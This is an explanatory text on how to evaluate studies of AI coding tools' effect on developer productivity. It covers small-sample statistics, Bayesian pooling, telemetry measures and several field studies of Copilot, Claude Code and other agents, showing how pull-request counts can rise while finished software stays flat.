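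A very slow session alone doesn't justify excluding the participant. It may reflect a recording error, but it may also have happened because the assistant misled the developer, which is an effect the study should detect. Researchers should set exclusion rules before they see the results, and apply them without knowing who used AI.

Subgroup estimates are even more fragile. In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found a speedup of roughly 25% for people with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, but that group had only one developer. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours of experience before the study began. Adding that person's tasks moves the estimate to about zero.

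People often claim a difference between subgroups because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose AI saves junior developers 30% of their time, with an interval from 5% to 49%, and senior developers 15%, with an interval from 38% saved to 16% lost. Only the juniors' saving is significant. But the difference between the two savings has a *p*-value of about 0.4, so the data provide hardly any evidence that juniors benefit more. To test this directly, Becker and colleagues add an interaction to their regression:

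log *T* = *α* + *β*₁ · AI + *β*₂ · *X* + *β*₃ · (AI × *X*) + *δ* · log(forecast) + *ε*.

*X* is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The effect of AI is *β*₁ outside the subgroup and *β*₁ + *β*₃ inside it, so the two effects differ only if *β*₃ is not zero.

*Preregistration* makes such claims easier to judge. Before collecting data, the researchers publish their main outcome, their rules for exclusion, and the subgroups they will compare. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which analyses they had planned. Gelman also tells students and colleagues to simulate a study before running it. They invent data with a known effect, run the planned analysis on it, and see how often the analysis recovers that effect. For a study with 30 participants, this takes an afternoon and may show that the design can't answer the question.

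### Bayesian estimates and pooling

The prior in a Bayesian analysis can counteract exaggeration. If the prior and the study's estimate both have a normal distribution,

new estimate = *w* · study's estimate + (1 − *w*) · prior average,

*w* = prior variance / (prior variance + standard error²).

Suppose the study with 12 people per group finds a barely significant time saving of 47% (−0.64 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.33). An analyst who expects no effect on average, and thinks anything beyond a 44% saving or an 80% slowdown is unlikely, would use a prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. The study's result then gets a weight of 46%, and the estimated saving falls to 25%, with a credible interval from 52% less time to 15% more.

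With a much vaguer prior, with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated saving would still be 44%. The choice of prior therefore matters a great deal in a study of this size, as it did in the Bayesian analysis by Borg and colleagues. It would hardly matter with 202 people per group, because the data would get a weight of 93% even with the narrower prior. Researchers with small samples should report the result under several priors, so that readers who disagree with one can use another.

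Pooling studies is another way to reduce uncertainty. If 17 teams each ran the same experiment with 12 people per group and published every result, the combined data would be about as informative as one experiment with 204 per group. But if journals accepted only the significant results, the average published *d* would be about 1.0 instead of 0.3, and adding more studies would only make people more confident in an estimate that is too high.

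Studies also use different tools, tasks and participants, so their true effects differ. A *random-effects* model allows for this by treating each study's result as the sum of an average effect, a deviation particular to that study, and chance error. The typical size of this deviation can't be estimated from a single study, so it has to come from a prior.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the 2025 trial, tries five such priors. One is deliberately vague, and the other four come from collections of medical and economic trials. The estimated slowdown within METR's trial fell by only one or two percentage points. Whether AI tools of that period slowed developers down on average across similar trials was much less certain, with a 66% to 79% probability that they did. The predicted result of another trial was less certain still. With the most informative prior, developers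 using AI could take anywhere from half to 2.4 times as long as those working without it, and with the vague prior, from about an eighth to more than nine times as long.

These ranges depend mostly on assumptions about how much trials differ, and nobody knows whether trials of AI assistants differ as much as trials of medicines. But the reanalysis separates two claims that people often confuse. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed those 16 developers on those tasks, but weak evidence about what a trial with other developers would have found, even with the same tools.

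### How to read a published small study

A reader can check for most of these problems in a few minutes using only the paper and a calculator. One result to check this way is Hyun and colleagues' finding that Few-Shot prompting worked best on the larger project. People who used it passed 48% of the tests on average, compared with 32% to 33% for the other three patterns.

1. Count the people behind the particular claim. The study had 36 participants, but only 24 worked on the project, so this comparison has six people per pattern.

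2. Find out who decided which person got which condition. The researchers balanced the groups by experience and version of ChatGPT, but the assignment was not purely random. With six people per group, differences in skill could remain either way.

3. Count the comparisons the researchers could have reported. They tested Few-Shot against each of the other patterns and found *p*-values of 0.02 for Alternative Approaches and 0.0005 for Cognitive Verifier, with no significant difference from Reflection. Multiplying by three for the three tests raises 0.02 to 0.06.

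4. Recalculate a number. The researchers used a rank test, which considers only the order of the scores. There are 924 ways to divide 12 people into two groups of six, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/924, or about 0.002. The reported 0.0005 can't be right for this comparison. The corrected value would still be significant after multiplying by three, since every Few-Shot user did better than every Cognitive Verifier user.

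5. Work out the smallest estimate that could have been significant. With six people per group, it is about *d* = 1.1 by the formula used above. If the true effect is 0.5, any significant estimate is more than twice too large, so the gap of 15 or 16 percentage points is probably too optimistic.

6. Check whether the advice goes further than the tests. The paper also suggests that people can raise their productivity by about 24% if they add their own explanations to the material they paste into the chatbot. This compares eight people who passed 96 tests on average with eight who passed 77, and the difference was not significant. The data allow for a gain of that size, but they don't establish that there is any gain.

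7. Decide what the result is good enough for. Including worked examples in a prompt costs little, so a developer could reasonably try it on this evidence. A company that wanted to train all its staff to do so should first ask for a preregistered experiment with random assignment and two patterns, which would need about 63 people in each group to detect a medium effect reliably.

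## Checking experiments against company data

Once all of a company's developers rely on AI, a trial without it is hard to run, but the company still has records of their work from before and after they adopted it. *Telemetry*, the activity data that development tools collect automatically, can cover thousands of developers over months or years of real work. Nobody has to volunteer, estimate their hours or give up AI. Chen and Stratton, for example, used about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data link code changes to task lists, calendars, personnel records and the use of AI tools.

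Researchers who use company data can't control the tasks. A team may spend March on a new payment system and April on small repairs. The logs don't record how difficult each job was or what it was worth to customers. They also record little of the design discussions or the help that senior developers give junior ones.

### How each measure can mislead

Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it, and telemetry can count something at each stage. AI can improve all of these counts without giving users more useful software.

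| Measure | How it can improve without more useful software |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | An agent writes a long solution where a short one would do |
| Commits | An agent saves its work after every small step |
| Merged pull requests | Developers split one change into several, or reviewers approve changes they haven't read |
| Review time | Software approves changes that a person used to read |
| Defects | Reviewers look less closely and find fewer of them |
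| Releases | A team publishes the same work in smaller updates, or releases apps that nobody uses |

Rates can also mislead. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests in a month, and 5 of them reverse an earlier, faulty change. A year later it merges 200 in a month, including 8 reversals. The share has fallen from 5% to 4%, which looks like better quality, but the team is undoing 60% more changes.

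### Three field experiments with 4,867 developers

Researchers can combine telemetry with random assignment. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer began in 2022 and 2023. The companies randomly chose which developers could use GitHub Copilot, or use it first, when it mainly completed code. The researchers counted each pull request as a completed task and found that using Copilot increased the weekly number of pull requests by 26.08%.

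The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Even with data from 4,867 developers, a company can't tell whether to plan for a gain of 6% or 46%.

| Company | Developers in the experiment | Estimated increase | Standard error | Weight in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 27.4% | 12.9 points | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | 17.9% | 18.7 points | 30% |
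| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | 54.0% | 42.6 points | 6% |

The combined estimate weights each result by 1 divided by its squared standard error. The manufacturer's experiment was the largest but gets the least weight, because all its developers had access within about six weeks, leaving no comparison group after that.

Output also varied a lot from week to week. Developers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture. Many developers who received access didn't use it. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, 8.5% of the treatment group signed up, compared with 0.5% of the control group. As in an encouragement design, a small difference in use makes the estimate imprecise. A gap of 8 percentage points multiplies the standard error by 12.5. Email reminders raised use to 42.5% in early 2023, but about two months later Microsoft gave the control group access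 too. Cui and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the weeks in which use differed most.

The comparison group was made up of randomly chosen colleagues, so earlier differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result, but chance is a more serious possibility. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. The rough estimate from that experiment was a 39% decrease, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and including it lowers the combined increase to 21%. At Accenture, developers with access to the assistant also received training and encouragement from managers, which might also have affected their output.

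Copilot users compiled their code 38% more often, which might mean that they got more done or that they relied more on trial and error. With Copilot, developers who had recently joined Microsoft completed 39% more pull requests and longer-serving developers completed 13% more, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21).

In the 2022 Copilot trial with freelancers, the rate of work rose about five times as much as in these field experiments, partly because the freelancers only had to write code.

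Cui and colleagues also analyzed the data without using the random assignment, by comparing changes in output between developers who had adopted Copilot and those who hadn't. This gave a combined increase of only 6.2%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, which was lower than the randomized estimate. At Accenture, the non-randomized estimate was higher than the randomized one, at 53% compared with 18%. The randomized estimates are too imprecise to prove the non-randomized ones wrong, but the small standard error of the non-randomized estimates doesn't account for selection effects.

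### Comparing companies that adopt AI at different times

Most company data come from non-randomized rollouts. To analyze them, researchers often use *staggered difference-in-differences*, which extends the before-and-after comparison from the Cursor studies to adopters that start on different dates. In this invented example, company A adopts AI in March, company B in September, and company C not at all. The numbers are merged pull requests per developer per month.

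| Company | February | June | August | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (adopts in March) | 10 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| B (adopts in September) | 10 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| C (never adopts) | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

1. Calculate how much A changed around its adoption. From February to June it gained 4 pull requests.

2. Calculate the change over the same months at companies without AI. B and C each gained 1.

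3. Subtract. AI's estimated effect at A is 4 − 1 = 3 pull requests.

4. Repeat for the next adopter. B gained 4 from August to December while C gained 1, so the effect is again 3.

5. Average the effects over all adopters.

Using A as a comparison for B in step 4 would be a mistake. A already has AI, and its developers are still getting better at using it, so A gains 3 pull requests between August and December. Subtracting that from B's gain would leave an estimated effect of only 1 pull request. Older versions of the method made such comparisons automatically, but newer ones avoid them.

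Chen and Stratton applied this design to 718 companies, comparing early adopters with companies that adopted later or not at all. They consider it plausible that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. They reason that the timing of adoption depends partly on how long a company needs for security checks, legal approval and small pilots, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing.

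| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small increase (not significant) | Small increase (not significant) |

The last row comes from Jira, which teams use to track their work. Companies close a task there once the code is in use, and an "epic" once a whole feature or project is complete. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12% in this final output, but not a smaller one.

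After companies adopted agents, code review took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. They also considered whether the tasks had become bigger, which would make a flat count misleading. A machine-learning model predicted how long an engineer would need for each task, and the average did not change.

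The main rival explanation is that companies changed something else when they adopted AI. If a company buys agents just as it starts a difficult new product, its output of finished features may stall for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers at the comparison companies may also have used AI privately, which would make its effect look smaller. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, gave other possible reasons for the gap when discussing an earlier version of the paper. Developers may spend the time they save on testing and cleaning up old code, or companies may be keeping AI away from their most important features. The extra testing could be valuable even if it is never counted as a finished task.

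### Microsoft's command-line agents

In early 2026, many engineers at Microsoft began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two coding agents that work from the command line. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied those who used either tool in the week of January 5. The researchers estimate that these engineers merged 24.0% more pull requests over the next four months than they would have otherwise, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

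The researchers built a *synthetic control* from engineers who never used either agent. They divided a sample of these engineers into ten groups and used 15 months of earlier data to find the combination of groups that best tracked the adopters' output. They then used that combination to estimate what the adopters' output would have been after January 5 without an agent. Company-wide holidays and deadlines affect both adopters and non-adopters, so their effects largely cancel out.

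Self-selection is the main rival explanation. People who try a new agent in its first week may be enthusiasts, or may have just started a project with many small changes. The researchers tested the method by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. This result is reassuring about the months before the rollout, but the test couldn't detect something that changed for the adopters in January.

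The gain did not fade noticeably during the four months. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, with widely overlapping intervals. In open-source projects that adopted Cursor, by contrast, the increase in code was short-lived.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared weeks when an engineer used agents more with weeks when the same engineer used them less. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used one on at least five days. These figures are weaker evidence because someone who takes a week's vacation uses no agent and merges very little, which would produce the same pattern even if agents were useless. The researchers treat this result as an association, because people may use agents most in weeks with easier tasks.

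In a similar comparison, Copilot CLI users gained 25% and Claude Code users gained 11%. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs all three researchers. The company also gave the two tools to different groups of engineers, so differences between the engineers may explain the gap.

Pull requests increased by 26% in the experiments by Cui and colleagues, 23% with agents in Chen and Stratton's data, and 24% at Microsoft. These figures are similar, but they measure different things. Cui and colleagues estimated the effect of code completion on people who used it. Chen and Stratton's figure covers whole companies, including employees who never used an agent. The engineers at Microsoft already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the additional increase from command-line agents. The similarity is therefore partly a coincidence and isn't evidence of a fixed effect of AI.

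### An order to double merged pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

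The company reached its target, but that doesn't show that AI caused the whole increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the earlier level as use accumulated. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so the method can't show how much of it was due to AI. For example, better automatic reviewers might have raised output across the company, but so might pressure to meet the target. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output of pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09.

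Even the lower figure depends on the method. When the researchers summarized the effect of adoption as a single step, a simple analysis gave a 42% increase. Comparing developers only within the same calendar month reduced it to 22%. Two newer methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted AI, gave 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use. Also, few developers still worked without AI by early 2026.

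The company had announced the measure in advance, so developers had a reason to game it. He et al. checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers were active on about one more day per month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. These findings are good arguments against crude gaming, but AI tends to write more code for the same job, so a pull request could be longer and still cover less work. More bug fixes could also mean more bugs. The researchers say that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

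The company's reviewers could not keep up, as total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality. This evidence is limited because most lasting maintainability problems do not show up as reversals. Controlled experiments in which new developers take over the code can test maintainability more directly. The count of merged pull requests also did not account for spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

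The company placed no limits on AI spending and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant. He and colleagues therefore consider their result closer to an upper limit than to what an average company should expect.

### Code written and software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from written code to published releases. Their estimates for developers who had adopted completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents shrink at every stage:

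| Outcome | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers matched each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier because many developers from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. However, the estimate can also include the effects of anything else that changed on GitHub within that year.

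The most obvious alternative explanation for the large increases in code is that people adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues included only matched developers who had submitted a pull request on the corresponding date. They also applied the method to two non-AI products, a paid GitHub subscription and a tool for packaging software, and found very small effects. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain the increases.

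The multiples don't apply to a company's total output, because they average each person's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%, from 101 to 112. The stages also cover different people. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published one shortly before adopting AI, and most had not. Among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, 57,377 people contributed to the estimate for commits but only 7,335 to the one for releases. Some of the decline between stages could therefore come from differences between these groups.

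The data cover only public projects, which leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to find out whether people use the additional software. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, although the number changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four marketplaces. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. This part of the study has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without AI.

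MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers attribute the smaller increase in releases to human bottlenecks, which they expect better AI to relieve.

### How faster developers and flat output can both be true

A hypothetical team of ten developers spends 320 hours a week writing and reviewing code. A pull request takes 6 hours to write and 2 to review, so the team finishes 320/8 = 40 a week, spending 240 hours on writing and 80 on review. AI then cuts the writing time per pull request by 20%, to 4.8 hours.

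| Situation | Written per week | Reviewed and released per week |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 40 |
| With AI, still 80 hours of review | 50 | 40 |
| With AI, after moving hours from writing to review | 47 | 47 |
| With AI, after moving hours, but each review takes 3.2 hours | 40 | 40 |

In the second row, developers write 25% more but customers get nothing extra. The review queue grows by ten pull requests a week, so after two months the team has about two weeks of reviewing to catch up on. If developers spend more of their time on review, the team releases 18% more. But if AI-assisted changes are also harder to check, the extra review time can cancel out the 1.2 hours saved on writing each one. An experiment that measured time only up to submission would find the same 20% time saving in all three situations with AI.

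Demirer and colleagues describe such bottlenecks with a more flexible model, in which extra code can partly make up for scarce human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, output there is multiplied by

[*θ* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. The decline the researchers observed between stages fits a *σ* of 0.25, which means extra code replaces very little human effort. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is the most that any amount could. Because the researchers obtained *σ* from that decline, the model describes the bottleneck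 but doesn't independently prove that one exists.

The limit applies only while human effort in the later stages stays the same. The company with the doubling target avoided it by having software do much of the reviewing, so more code got through but people read less of it. Other companies could assign more reviewers or merge only the changes they need.

A company can check whether review is its bottleneck by recording how long pull requests wait at each stage. A growing queue before review would support that explanation. If the queue stays short and releases still don't increase, the company should check other explanations, such as slow product decisions or extra pull requests that nobody needed.
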